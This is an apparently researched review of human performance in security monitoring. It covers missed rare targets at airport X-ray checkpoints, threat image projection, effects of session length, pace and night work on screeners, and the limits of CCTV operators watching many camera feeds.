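Feedback strengthens the habit. Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts in experiments where observers learned after every picture whether they were right. At low prevalence, they nearly always learned that "no" was correct. Most operators never find out whether an unflagged bag or passer-by was harmless, so laboratory results may exaggerate the shift in their case. But real threats are far rarer than the 2–5% typical of the experiments, and larger differences in prevalence produced larger shifts.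 It is hard to say which matters more at a real checkpoint.

### Slips of the hand

Fleck and Mitroff suggested instead that after pressing "absent" hundreds of times, people may see the target but press "absent" again before they can stop themselves. To test this, they gave ten more observers an extra key for reversing the previous answer. Before corrections, these observers missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools at 50%, 10% and 2% prevalence, much like the observers without the extra key. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. At 2% prevalence, more than half of the misses were slips that the observers noticed straight away.

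Fleck and Mitroff's data are too limited to support their conclusion that prevalence has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves. The remaining difference between 4% and 10% was not statistically significant, but a study with ten observers could easily miss a real difference. The task was also easy, because anyone who looks at a photograph of a hammer knows what it is, whereas recognising a knife seen edge-on under a laptop takes more judgement.

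Jeremy Wolfe's group replied in 2009 with three experiments on realistic X-ray images of luggage. Observers could again correct their last answer, and the prevalence effect remained. Slips of the hand also don't explain the mixed-target experiment of 2005 well. About half of the pictures contained a target, so the observers had no reason to develop a habit of pressing "no", yet they missed half of the rarest targets.

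Slips probably explain many misses in fast, easy searches and fewer in hard ones. Screeners typically spend 3–5 seconds on a bag, according to Fleck and Mitroff, while radiologists spend 30–90 seconds on a scan. Letting screeners reverse the conveyor belt is an easy precaution either way, but it only helps if they have noticed the threat.

### A better detector makes its own misses rarer

Automated systems change the prevalence that an operator faces. In the railway station example, 1 in 5,000 passers-by is wanted, but the prevalence is about 1 in 7 among the alerts and about 1 in 25,000 among everyone else.

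For rare targets, the prevalence among unflagged cases is approximately p × (1 − H), where p is the overall prevalence and H is the system's hit rate. It falls in direct proportion to the system's miss rate:

| System's hit rate | Wanted people missed | Prevalence among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 95% | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 98% | 0.4 | 1 in 250,000 |

If the prevalence effect continues at such low values, an operator who inspects the unflagged cases will find a smaller share of the system's misses as the system improves. This is an inference, because the experimenters described above set prevalence by choosing the pictures, whereas a detector also changes which targets remain. Those targets may be unusually hard for a person to spot, or hard only for software.

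A direct test would keep the bags the same, improve only the detector, and measure what share of its remaining misses the screeners find. Zhou's small subway simulation comes fairly close. Its student participants added less to the more accurate systems, as the inference predicts, but those systems also left them fewer errors to correct.

A better detector can still be worth buying, even if operators become less likely to notice the people it misses. Suppose operators find half of the four people the first system misses each day, so two get through. If a better system misses only one and the operators' chance of noticing that person falls to a quarter, an average of 0.75 get through. The total is lower, but the operators now find an average of 0.25 people a day instead of 2 for the same amount of work, so it would be a mistake to count on them to catch whatever the better system misses.

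Prevalence should also affect how well operators clear people who are wrongly flagged. An operator whose alerts are nearly all true, like those from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition, will expect the next one to be true, as the observers with targets in 98% of bags did. The rare event here is a mismatch between two faces. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which people comparing unfamiliar faces missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback. Officers get feedback when they stop the person and find out who it is. A very accurate system may therefore make its few false alerts harder to recognise, although this too is an inference.

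### How threat image projection works

If people miss threats because they rarely see any, one remedy is to show them more. Threat image projection does this at airport checkpoints, and many countries require it, according to Becker and colleagues.

While a passenger's bag passes through the X-ray machine, the system inserts a picture of a gun, an explosive or some other threat from a library into the image of the bag. The screener sees a bag that seems to contain a weapon and has to decide about it as usual. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately displays a message that it was a test image. The system also records each screener's results, and in the United States a screener whose monthly result falls below a set standard has to take remedial training.

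The score lets airports count misses because the location of every test image is known, much as police can count misses by planting known people in a crowd. The score is more precise when each screener sees more test images. Suppose a screener inspects 10,000 bags in a month, 100 of them (1%) with a test image, and finds 80 of those images. Chance alone would typically move that result by about 4 percentage points either way. If only 25 of the images are explosives, the typical variation for explosives would be about 8 points, so a single bad month is weak evidence about whether the screener can recognise bombs.

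Under alarm-only screening, test images could reach screeners only among the alerts, so the score would contain nothing about threats that the software misses.

### Evidence that test images raise detection

Becker and colleagues tested the principle in the laboratory by having people search for a T among L-shaped distractors. In the first experiment, 102 students searched displays of which 10% contained a T. In some blocks the researchers added 50 displays with a T, each followed by feedback that circled the T in red. Some students got these as "probes" spread through the task, and others got them in a burst in which half of the displays had a T. Both methods raised detection of the ordinary targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In the later eye-tracking experiment, probes raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%.

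A further experiment separated the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing more targets. Probes raised detection even when students got no feedback on them, so Becker and colleagues think probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. Feedback still helped, possibly because it showed students the probes they had missed.

It is less certain whether this happens at airports. In research that Becker and colleagues cite, detection rates rose at airports that introduced threat image projection compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may also differ from others in training or management, and outsiders cannot easily check the results because the performance data are classified.

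Test images are also much rarer at airports than probes were in the first laboratory experiment. There, a sixth of all displays in the probe condition were probes, which raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. At airports, test images raise the share with an explosive to only about 1–2%. This is far higher than the frequency of real bombs, but the volunteers in 2005 still missed 30% of targets at a prevalence of 1%. Even if test images work as intended, they may only raise prevalence from an extremely low level that has not been studied to the low end of the range tested in the laboratory.

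More test images would probably raise detection further, but each one takes up time, and screeners who expect more threats may report more harmless bags. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. The students looking for a T did not make more false alarms, but a T is much easier to tell from an L than a bomb is from a laptop battery.

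An organisation could instead spend the time having a second person check each image. In breast cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. At an airport, a second screener for every bag would cost far more than test images, and laboratory results are mixed on whether a second searcher reduces the prevalence effect.

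### Threats that are not in the library

Test images help most with threats that resemble them. Becker and colleagues had 160 students search for both a T and an O, and varied which letter appeared in the test images. When all the test images showed one letter, detection of that letter improved more than in any other condition, but detection of the other letter did not improve. In the eye-tracking experiment, four-fifths of the test images showed one letter, and students looked first at the distractors that resembled it. This suggests that test images draw attention towards items that resemble them and away from unfamiliar targets.

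By the same logic, a library full of guns may do little to help people detect bombs, and one with last year's bombs may do little to help them detect a new design. But the result is only a limited guide to real threats, because a T and an O have almost no features in common. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group, bursts of practice with guns and knives improved detection of guns and knives that had not appeared in the practice. Becker and colleagues think a varied set of weapons might prepare people for weapons in general, but nobody has yet shown this for a threat that looks really different from those in the set.

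Another approach is to train screeners on harmless objects. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items and then searched simulated bags for threats. They could search effectively by looking for anything that did not belong to a familiar category. This training does not require predicting the next weapon, and it teaches screeners to recognise harmless items, which they must do to clear a bag. It should help least with a bomb built into a laptop, because the screener would recognise the laptop as a permitted item.

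## Long sessions, night shifts and heavy queues at the X-ray screen

Fatigue, which people often blame for missed threats, covers three separate things: how long a screener has watched without a break, how much sleep the screener has lost, and how fast the bags arrive. A break helps after a long watch, but it doesn't make up for lost sleep or add another screener. Long sessions at a fast pace mostly lead to missed threats, whereas night shifts mostly lead to needless searches.

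### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He designed a test, described by Hemmerich and colleagues, in which a pointer moved round a plain white background in regular steps and observers had to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. During a two-hour watch, they detected far fewer of these double jumps after the first half hour, and detection then kept falling, but more slowly. Mackworth published the result in 1948. According to Klein and Feltmate, he also found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline. Telling observers how well they were doing also worked, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

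Psychologists still disagree about what declines during a long watch. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers keep their sensitivity but adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. That same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. The pace of events seemed to explain the difference, because Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded about every five seconds and Broadbent and Gregory's about once a minute or less. In 1995 See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found losses of sensitivity in most kinds of task, with an average effect size of 0.71, which is fairly large.

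Thomson and colleagues have since argued that much of this loss is an artefact of how researchers calculate sensitivity when observers make almost no false alarms. Suppose an observer's hit rate falls from 90% to 80% only because the criterion has become stricter. If the false-alarm rate started at 0.2%, it should fall to about 0.05%. But with 200 harmless items in each half of the session, the observer will probably make no false alarms in either half. Researchers can't calculate d′ from a rate of zero, so they replace it with a small number, such as half a false alarm in 200. Because they use the same number for both halves, the calculated d′ falls from 4.1 to 3.6 although the observer's sensitivity hasn't changed.

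Klein and Feltmate accept that this artefact exists and that moments of inattention can produce a similar one, but they think it is unjustified to dismiss all losses of sensitivity as artefacts. Hemmerich and colleagues describe newer studies that avoid the problem by varying how visible the signal is. One found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. Later studies with the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. The evidence for the vigilance decrement is therefore strongest for a stricter criterion and weakest for a loss of sensitivity.

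One explanation for the stricter criterion is that observers begin by expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 studies that supports this explanation. On this account, part of the vigilance decrement is the prevalence effect developing during a single session. Experienced screeners already know that threats are rare, so their performance should decline less than that of volunteers new to the task.

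### An hour at the X-ray screen

European rules allow screeners to inspect X-ray images for 20 minutes before they must take a 10-minute break or move to another task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, report that the limit did not come from research on X-ray screening. An airport security expert told them that it probably came from vigilance experiments, in which detection often fell after about 15 minutes. Those experiments mostly used simple signals like Mackworth's pointer, whereas a screener has to search a crowded picture for several kinds of threat and make a decision about every bag.

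Three years earlier, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, tested screeners in a 60-minute simulation. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening and the other worked straight through. Detection performance didn't fall in either group and breaks didn't affect it, but screeners who took breaks reported less distress. When one bag in eight contained a threat, screeners in both groups made fewer false alarms after the first 20 minutes and became faster throughout the hour.

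In an older laboratory study that the 2023 paper describes, professional screeners worked four one-hour blocks. After the first hour, their hits, false alarms and response times all fell, which also suggests a stricter criterion for reporting a threat.

The 2020 simulation also showed that d′ can mislead for baggage. The usual formula assumes that threats and harmless bags vary equally in how suspicious they look, but the screeners' answers fitted a model in which threats vary about 1.7 times as much. Under that model, a screener with 85% hits and 10% false alarms who starts to need stronger evidence before reporting a threat might end up with 79% hits and 5% false alarms. By the usual formula, d′ would rise from 2.3 to 2.5, even though the screener was no better at telling threats from harmless bags. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend dₐ, which allows for the unequal spread.

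The 2023 study tested longer sessions at a working airport. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or to the usual 20, and analysed only those who had completed at least eight sessions, 22 in the longer-session group and 19 in the other. Both groups inspected cabin bags from a room near the checkpoint. The trial lasted 18 weeks and covered 436,512 images, though the researchers discarded the first two weeks. The national aviation authorities allowed the trial on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped at once if security was at risk. The researchers measured hit rates using the test images of threat image projection.

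| Average per screener | Sessions of up to 60 minutes | Usual 20-minute sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Test images detected | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The differences in the last three rows were not statistically significant. Screeners who worked the longer sessions didn't report more distress or worry, and they felt more engaged in the work.

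However, these screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so the data from the later minutes of long sessions come disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. This probably didn't distort the results much, because screeners ended only 129 of the 1,170 sessions themselves for reasons such as tiredness. But the study didn't test a rule that required everyone to screen for an hour. In a survey at the end, 15 of the screeners said that screening became difficult after an average of about 39 minutes and that the ideal session length averaged about 32 minutes.

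Field evidence on the vigilance decrement is scarce. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four real-world studies, including one on baggage. One radar study found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, and another, with 16 air traffic radar operators, found none. The count omits at least two other field studies that measured detection during sessions at airports.

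### When the bags come quickly

Buser and colleagues found that the hit rate fell during a session when screeners inspected many images per minute, but not significantly when the pace was average or slow. The group averages do not show this difference.

They also describe an earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez, which found the same pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners viewed more than 5.4 images per minute, their hit rate was 94% at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The miss rate therefore rose from 6% to 13%, with most of the increase in the last ten minutes.

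Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed many more test images, 642,035 from 1,482 screeners at one European airport over two years. These screeners worked the usual sessions, and the analysis excluded any longer than 25 minutes. Detection fell slightly during a session, and a little more steeply at a fast pace.

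The papers report these effects as odds ratios, which are hard to picture, so the table converts them into hit rates. "Early" and "late" mean one standard deviation before and after the average moment in a session, and "slow" and "fast" mean one standard deviation below and above the airport's average pace.

| Pace | Buser and colleagues, up to 60 minutes: early | Late | Latscha and colleagues, up to 25 minutes: early | Late |
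|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 86.8% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| Average | 86.9% | 85.2% | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| Fast | 86.9% | 81.4% | 87.1% | 86.3% |

Early in a session, pace hardly mattered at either airport. Late in the longer sessions, a screener working at a fast pace missed about 19% of the test images, compared with 13% early on. Late in the short sessions, the increase was less than one percentage point. So neither long sessions nor a fast pace seems to do much harm alone, but the two together do. (The hit rates start at almost the same level by coincidence, since airports use different test images.)

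The hit rate at an average pace in the longer trial may have fallen slightly, even though it appeared stable. The trial had only 6,332 usable test images from the group with long sessions, and its margin of error doesn't rule out a fall of about 3.5 points. Latscha and colleagues had about a hundred times as many test images and did find a small decline. Detection probably declines slightly in any session, and small studies have too few test images to detect it.

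Another difficulty is that both studies measured pace as the number of images a screener inspected per minute. A screener who hurries will inspect more images and may also miss more, even if the queue is no longer than usual. Hurrying probably isn't the whole explanation, because the supply of bags must have set much of the pace. In the longer trial, screeners inspected roughly seven images a minute and spent 3.6 seconds on each, so they were deciding about a bag less than half of the time.

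Two common theories of the vigilance decrement fit this pattern poorly. If people missed threats because they were bored, they should do worst when few bags arrive, but these screeners did worst when many did. If they had used up their mental resources, we would expect them to slow down, but they sped up and sent fewer bags to be searched. Buser and colleagues prefer Rubinstein's theory that people speed up, without quite deciding to, because they want to save effort. They then search for less time and give fewer "threat" answers, both right and wrong.

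Latscha and colleagues consider this theory plausible too, but one of their results doesn't fit it neatly. Over a session, screeners became faster on the test images they missed, while the time they took to find a threat hardly changed.

If the theory is right, passengers get through faster late in a busy session, and only the test images reveal that screeners are missing more threats. People also tend to depend more on automation when they are busy, according to research that Buser and colleagues cite. That would make a screener less likely to notice a bomb that the explosives detector hasn't marked. The field studies give one hit rate for all test images, so they can't show whether this happens.

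Differences between screeners were larger than any of these effects. In the longer trial, a screener one standard deviation below average found about 77% of the test images and a screener one standard deviation above found about 92%, as calculated from the published model. An airport might therefore detect more by choosing and training its screeners well than by adjusting their sessions.

### Nights and lost sleep

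In *Effects of Night Work, Sleep Loss and Time on Task*, Basner, Rubinstein and colleagues (2008) had 24 volunteers search simulated X-ray images of luggage every two hours for five days. The volunteers stayed awake for one 35-hour stretch, through a night of work and the following day. Each test contained 200 bags, a quarter of them with a gun or a knife.

At night, the volunteers' false alarm rate was 16% higher than normal, but they did not miss more weapons (Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues, 2024, *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*). On the day after the sleepless night, they found significantly fewer weapons. Their accuracy, measured by A′, another index of sensitivity, fell in both periods.

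The night result is the clearer evidence of lost sensitivity, because only false alarms rose. A looser criterion alone would have raised hits too. The next day's result is harder to interpret, because Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A′ can fall when only the criterion changes. Whatever the cause, a fall in hits at an airport would mean more missed threats.

Over the whole study, hits and false alarms rose and the volunteers answered faster. They seem to have adopted a looser criterion, the reverse of what happens when targets are rare, perhaps because one bag in four contained a weapon and they learned to expect one. Practice may also have raised their hits, so it would be a mistake to attribute this trend to tiredness. Within a session, time on task changed the volunteers' criterion and speed but not their accuracy.

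*Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment* reports a similar loss in a laboratory search task. Sensitivity fell considerably during night work, and on the first night it fell most when the search was difficult.

Riz à Porta and colleagues looked for the same effects at a European airport, using data on 1,437 screeners, about four million ordinary bags and 82,251 test images. They compared shifts that began between midnight and 3 a.m., between 3 and 6 a.m., and between 6 and 8 a.m. Because passengers and their luggage change during the day, the researchers compared screeners from different shifts at the same hour. At 8 a.m., for example, one screener may have worked for six hours and another for one, but both inspect bags from the same crowd.

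Screeners found about 95% of the test images, with no significant difference between shifts. They raised false alarms on about 14% of bags. This rate was 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts than on standard morning shifts, and 0.45 points higher on early morning shifts, or about 31 and 45 more needless searches per 10,000 bags. Screeners' speed also varied with how long they had probably been awake, but mostly by a fifth of a second or less, compared with an average of 8 seconds per image.

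A rise of 2–3% in false alarms is much smaller than the 16% in the laboratory. The main reason is probably that the volunteers had not slept, whereas most screeners presumably had. Screeners at this airport often worked up to three similar shifts in a row, so many would have had time to adjust. They could also express preferences about their hours, so people who cope badly with nights may have avoided them.

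The airport study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about ordinary night work but very little about screeners who haven't slept. It also left out shifts that began in the evening, and its shift times are estimates based on when screeners used the machines. The test images may also have been too easy to show a loss. If screeners find 95% of them, tiredness could still affect how well they detect a bomb inside a laptop while hardly changing the overall hit rate.

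An airport could test screeners for sleep loss instead of inferring it from the roster. Riz à Porta and colleagues mention a three-minute reaction test that predicted how well people searched luggage during a simulated night shift. The person presses a key as soon as a signal appears, and sleepy people respond late more often. The researchers suggest the test for work where false alarms do more harm than at airports, such as medical screening. It would also make sense at a checkpoint if the aim were to find the few screeners who have had no sleep.

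Automated alerts might protect operators from the effects of fatigue, but there is little evidence for this. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats using software that marked possible targets. Their performance didn't worsen as they stayed awake longer, but the researchers didn't test tired people without the software, so they couldn't tell whether it had helped. Performance was also so poor from the start that fatigue could hardly have made it much worse. Participants reported about 80% of the threats, but they also gave false alarms in 72–80% of the cases without one.

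### Screening away from the checkpoint

Some airports send X-ray images to a quiet room where screeners can't see or hear the queue. Latscha and colleagues compared this with screening at the checkpoint, using the same group of screeners in both places. At an airport where they measured noise, the average was 65 decibels at the checkpoint and 32 in the remote room.

Screeners missed 13.07% of the test images at the checkpoint. Their hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the remote room, so they missed about one threat fewer there for every eleven or twelve missed at the checkpoint. This gain is larger than the drop in hit rate over an ordinary 20-minute session, but smaller than the drop late in a long, busy one.

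Screeners in the remote room took about 0.6 seconds longer on the threats they missed, but were slightly faster on the ones they found. If they had simply worked more carefully, both times should have been longer. Latscha and colleagues think the screeners had become more willing to reject a bag because no impatient passengers were standing in front of them. If so, they probably also sent more harmless bags to be searched. The airport's system didn't record false alarms, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from better searching.

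The decline over a session was about the same in the quiet room as in the other location. It is uncertain whether quiet was what helped, because the two places may also have differed in lighting and other conditions. The results come from a single airport.

### What a shortage of screeners does

A checkpoint with too few screeners can give each of them more bags, keep them at the screen longer or let the queue grow.

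Suppose 12 screeners share the X-ray work, with 20 minutes on the screen and 10 minutes off. At any moment, eight of them are inspecting images. If 56 bags arrive per minute, each of the eight inspects seven. Now suppose two screeners are absent. Only about 6.7 of the remaining ten are at the screen on average, and the airport has these options:

| Response | Bags per screener per minute | Time on screen before a 10-minute break | Effect on the queue |
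|---|---|---|---|
| Work faster | 8.4 | 20 minutes | None |
| Work longer | 7 | 40 minutes | None |
| Change nothing | 7 | 20 minutes | About 560 more bags an hour |

The field studies suggest that having screeners work either faster or longer would reduce detection only slightly. Detection drops seriously when they do both, which a manager may be tempted to ask for when more staff are absent or more passengers arrive than expected. Letting the queue grow doesn't avoid the problem completely, because screeners speed up when they see a long queue, according to a field study that Latscha and colleagues cite. A remote room would help, since its screeners don't see the people waiting.

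### Should the 20-minute limit stay?

Buser and colleagues describe the European limit as a precaution that lacks clear evidence. After their field trial, they suggested that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes could be feasible, first in remote rooms and then at checkpoints, if trials at other airports gave similar results.

Longer sessions could also slow the pace, which strengthens their case. In the example above, moving from 20 to 40 minutes raises the number of screeners at the screen from 8 to 9.6 without hiring anybody, and each of them then inspects 5.8 bags a minute instead of seven. Detection might even improve. But the pace slows only if the airport uses the extra time to open more screens instead of employing fewer people. The gain is also smaller where screeners spend their time away from the screen searching bags or helping passengers, since somebody still has to do that work.

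The best argument for keeping the limit is that airports would be most tempted to extend sessions when they are busy, which is when long sessions do the most harm. In Meuter and Lacherez's study, most of the loss at a fast pace came after the first 20 minutes. A fixed limit prevents this without requiring a supervisor to judge, in front of a long queue, whether a screener is too tired to continue. It also delays passengers somewhat on quiet days, when an extra 20 minutes at the screen would probably do no harm. Given what a missed bomb could do, that delay seems acceptable until other airports have repeated the trial.

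A limit that depends on pace would fit the evidence better. Screeners could work for up to 40 minutes when few bags arrive and for 20 when many do. In the trial by Buser and colleagues, the pace was high for only 15% of the images, so most sessions could have been longer.

It is hard to decide what counts as a high pace. Meuter and Lacherez set the threshold at 5.4 images a minute because that was the median at their airport, but the average in the later trial was about seven. An airport could look for its own limit in its test images, but to detect a fall from 87% to 81% reliably, it would have to compare at least 700 test images from early in busy sessions with 700 from late in them. If 15% of images came at a high pace and one in 45 was a test image, that would take more than 400,000 bags, about as many as in the whole four-month trial.

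## Camera control rooms: many screens, few operators

An X-ray screener inspects one still image at a time, and every bag appears on the screen. An operator in a camera control room watches several moving scenes at once and usually has far more cameras than screens. Even an attentive operator can miss a robbery because the camera filming it isn't on any of the screens.

### What the operator does

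The operator typically faces a wall of screens showing small live pictures, called feeds, from many cameras. One or more spot monitors sit closer to the operator, each for examining a single feed in detail. The operator brings up another feed by entering the camera's number or picking it from a map. Many of the cameras also let the operator turn them or zoom in. Radio and telephone calls interrupt the watching.

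Some operators have other duties. The University of Hull's *cctv operators* (2020) describes a council control room in northern England whose staff also monitor telecare alarms, which elderly, disabled and vulnerable people use to call for help. The room opened in 1996, a year after 69 cameras were installed in two towns. Its staff now monitor 128 cameras in five towns.

In *See no evil*, a review of research on surveillance work, Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues distinguish reactive from proactive surveillance. In reactive surveillance, the operator responds to a reported incident. If a shop reports a thief, for example, the operator looks for a person of that description and follows them from camera to camera. In proactive surveillance, the operator watches for trouble that nobody has reported. Only proactive surveillance can catch what everyone else has missed, but it is hard to say what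 the operator should look for. Some managers simply tell operators to "do surveillance" or to "look out for incidents".

Few kinds of behaviour are suspicious in themselves. As Hodgetts and colleagues point out, looking around is normal in a shopping centre but odd in the queue at an airport screening desk. Operators therefore rely on experience and sometimes on prejudice. Researchers who observed them found that they often picked out young men, especially those in hooded sweatshirts or baseball caps. One such sign is enough for an operator to start watching someone, but no particular sign would show that the person is harmless, so the operator may keep watching for a long time while something more serious happens on another screen.

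### Cameras that nobody is watching

Hodgetts and colleagues cite control rooms with up to 50 screens, and others where one operator is responsible for as many as 175 cameras. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012), a review of the research on camera control rooms, describes a case in which three operators (two at night) shared 1,100 camera views. They looked at each view briefly and switched often. After reporting an incident to the police, they turned to other cameras, because watching until officers arrived would have left the other views unattended for too long.

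If these operators divided the views equally and looked at each for two seconds, one round would take about 12 minutes by day and 18 at night. The chance that an operator would look at the relevant camera during a one-minute robbery would be roughly 8% by day and 6% at night.

Thieves stole French crown jewels from the Louvre on 19 October 2025. Noël Corbin, who led the culture ministry's inquiry, told French senators that December that an outside camera had filmed the thieves, but nobody was watching its feed live. The control room didn't have enough screens to show all the feeds at once, and by the time staff brought up the right one, it was too late. Corbin said guards or police could have stopped the thieves from escaping if they had been about 30 seconds faster.

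In research that Schreibers and colleagues cite, operators with more than about 100 cameras each gave up proactive surveillance and mostly reacted to reports. Shop staff, passers-by and police officers then notice the incidents, and the operator uses the cameras to follow them up. Recordings can still help solve crimes. Hodgetts and colleagues mention a Scotland Yard review of 90 murder cases from one year, in which police used camera footage in 86 and considered it key to solving 65. But detectives can search recordings after a crime when they know roughly where and when it happened, so their success doesn't show that an operator would have noticed the crime as it took place.

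### How many pictures one person can watch

Even when the right feed is on display, the operator may be looking elsewhere. *Human factors requirements in the design of CCTV systems*, a 2018 draft standard, notes that people see sharply in only one or two degrees of a visual field about 70 degrees wide. On a screen a metre away, two degrees cover about 3.5 centimetres. The operator sees everything else with peripheral vision, which is sensitive to movement but poor at detail.

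The best-known experiment on the number of pictures is Tickner and Poulton's from 1973. According to the figures usually quoted from it, people detected about 84% of incidents when they watched nine television pictures and 64% when they watched 16. IAHSS Foundation's *Physical and Psychological Limitations*, a text on security staff, gives lower figures, which it credits to Donald. The last column of this table shows how many incidents an operator would detect if each picture contained one:

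| Source of the figures | Pictures or monitors | Share of incidents detected | Incidents detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAHSS Foundation | 1 | 85% | 0.9 |
| IAHSS Foundation | 4 | 74% | 3.0 |
| IAHSS Foundation | 6 | 58% | 3.5 |
| IAHSS Foundation | 9 | 53% | 4.8 |
| Tickner and Poulton | 9 | 84% | 7.6 |
| Tickner and Poulton | 16 | 64% | 10.2 |

The two sets of figures differ widely for nine pictures, probably because some incidents are much easier to see than others. In both sets, as the number of pictures grows, the operator detects a smaller share of the incidents shown but more incidents in total. Operators who watch only a few pictures detect most of the incidents in them but miss everything that happens elsewhere.

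Adding pictures of places where little happens, such as locked storerooms, can still reduce the number of incidents an operator finds. When an operator goes from nine pictures to 16, detection on the original nine falls from 84% to 64%. If each of those nine contains one incident, the operator finds 1.8 fewer. The seven new pictures add 4.5 detections if they also contain one incident each, but if they average fewer than about 0.4, the operator finds fewer incidents overall.

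The choice of cameras matters more than either detection rate. In a room with 128 cameras, 16 feeds chosen at random would contain one-eighth of all incidents. An operator who detected 64% of those would find 8% of the total. With nine random feeds and a detection rate of 84%, the operator would find 6%. If the operator chose 16 feeds that contained half of all incidents, the figure would rise to 32%, again at a detection rate of 64%. Trained operators seem to understand this. In an experiment that Hodgetts and colleagues describe, operators spent more time looking at a single feed they had chosen, shown on a separate screen, than at the display with many scenes.

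The number of pictures is also a crude measure of how much an operator has to look at. Stainer and colleagues found in 2017 that people detected less when there was more visual information, whether in one scene or spread across several. One camera above a crowded square may therefore demand as much attention as several in empty corridors. The draft standard partly allows for this by recommending no more than 12 pictures with a lot of movement, or 16 with little. Schreibers and colleagues cite field research that recommends limits of nine and 16 respectively. They also found that the literature on screens offered many considerations but no hard evidence, so these limits are best read as rules of thumb.

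### Do operators become useless after 20 minutes?

People in the security industry often claim that an operator can watch screens for only about 20 minutes. One influential source is a 1999 guide to school security by Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories, which the US National Institute of Justice published. Green wrote that experiments at Sandia about 20 years earlier had shown that most people's attention fell "well below acceptable levels" after 20 minutes of watching monitors. The guide gave no detection rates. A more dramatic claim, that operators miss up to 95% of activity after 22 minutes, usually goes back to a 2002 article in the trade magazine Security Oz.

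In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (2015), Donald and colleagues showed a 90-minute surveillance video to 42 working operators and 31 novices, who detected about half of the target behaviours. Detection declined over time among novices and generalist operators, but not among operators who specialised in surveillance.

This result is hard to reconcile with the 95% claim. If the targets were spread evenly over the video, and the viewers had detected all of them in the first 22 minutes but only 5% afterwards, they would have detected 28% overall, far less than half. The difference between specialists and the others also suggests that no single time limit fits everyone. The viewers still missed about half of the behaviours, so even a specialist who never tires may miss a great deal, and breaks that restore attention won't teach operators to recognise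 theft.

Shifts of around 20 minutes make sense for tasks that need intense, sustained attention, and *Understanding The Challenges of CCTV Monitoring*, by the security company SecuriGroup, recommends them. The draft standard allows 20 to 30 minutes for such tasks, followed by a five-minute break, but up to three hours for low-intensity monitoring. Three hours seems long, given how soon detection fell in Mackworth's two-hour watches and how often people miss threats when threats are rare.

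The draft standard suggests giving operators an extra mental task to keep them alert during quiet periods, as long as it doesn't require them to look away from the screens and they can stop it immediately. Telecare alarms don't fit these conditions well, because an operator can't abandon an elderly person who has fallen when a fight starts in the town centre. The two jobs may keep the operator busy on a quiet night, but they conflict when both become urgent.

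### Seeing the picture and keeping one's place

Small pictures may show that something is happening without showing what. Schreibers and colleagues cite guidance under which a person should fill at least 10% of the screen's height for an operator to detect them, and 50% for an operator to recognise someone they know. Suppose a person takes up half the height of a camera's picture. If the picture fills the screen, the operator can recognise the person. In a grid of four by four pictures, the same person takes up only 12.5% of the screen's height, which is enough to detect them but not to recognise them. (The percentages come from analogue television, and digital pictures vary in resolution, so they are only a rough guide.)

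An operator who sits twice as far from a screen needs a picture about twice as tall to see the same detail. Glare from windows and lamps also makes detail harder to see, because it reduces contrast and blurs the image. Wide-angle cameras cover more ground, but they show less detail near the edges and make distances hard to judge, which matters if the operator has to decide how close someone is standing to a railway track.

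Showing one large picture at a time can help. Schreibers and colleagues describe a trial in which ten traffic operators looked for objects on the hard shoulder. The operators detected objects more reliably when they checked pictures one at a time than when the screen showed four together, but they took somewhat longer. The extra time is acceptable if the object will still be there a minute later, but not if the operator is looking for a pickpocket.

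The operator also loses some understanding of the situation with each change of camera. CPNI's *human factors in CCTV control rooms*, a British guide to control room design, calls this understanding situation awareness and describes it as "knowing what is going on so you can figure out what to do". After every switch, an operator following a man through a town centre has to work out where the new camera is, which way it faces and where the man should appear. This is hardest at night, when darkness hides landmarks, and in rooms where colleagues can turn the same cameras.

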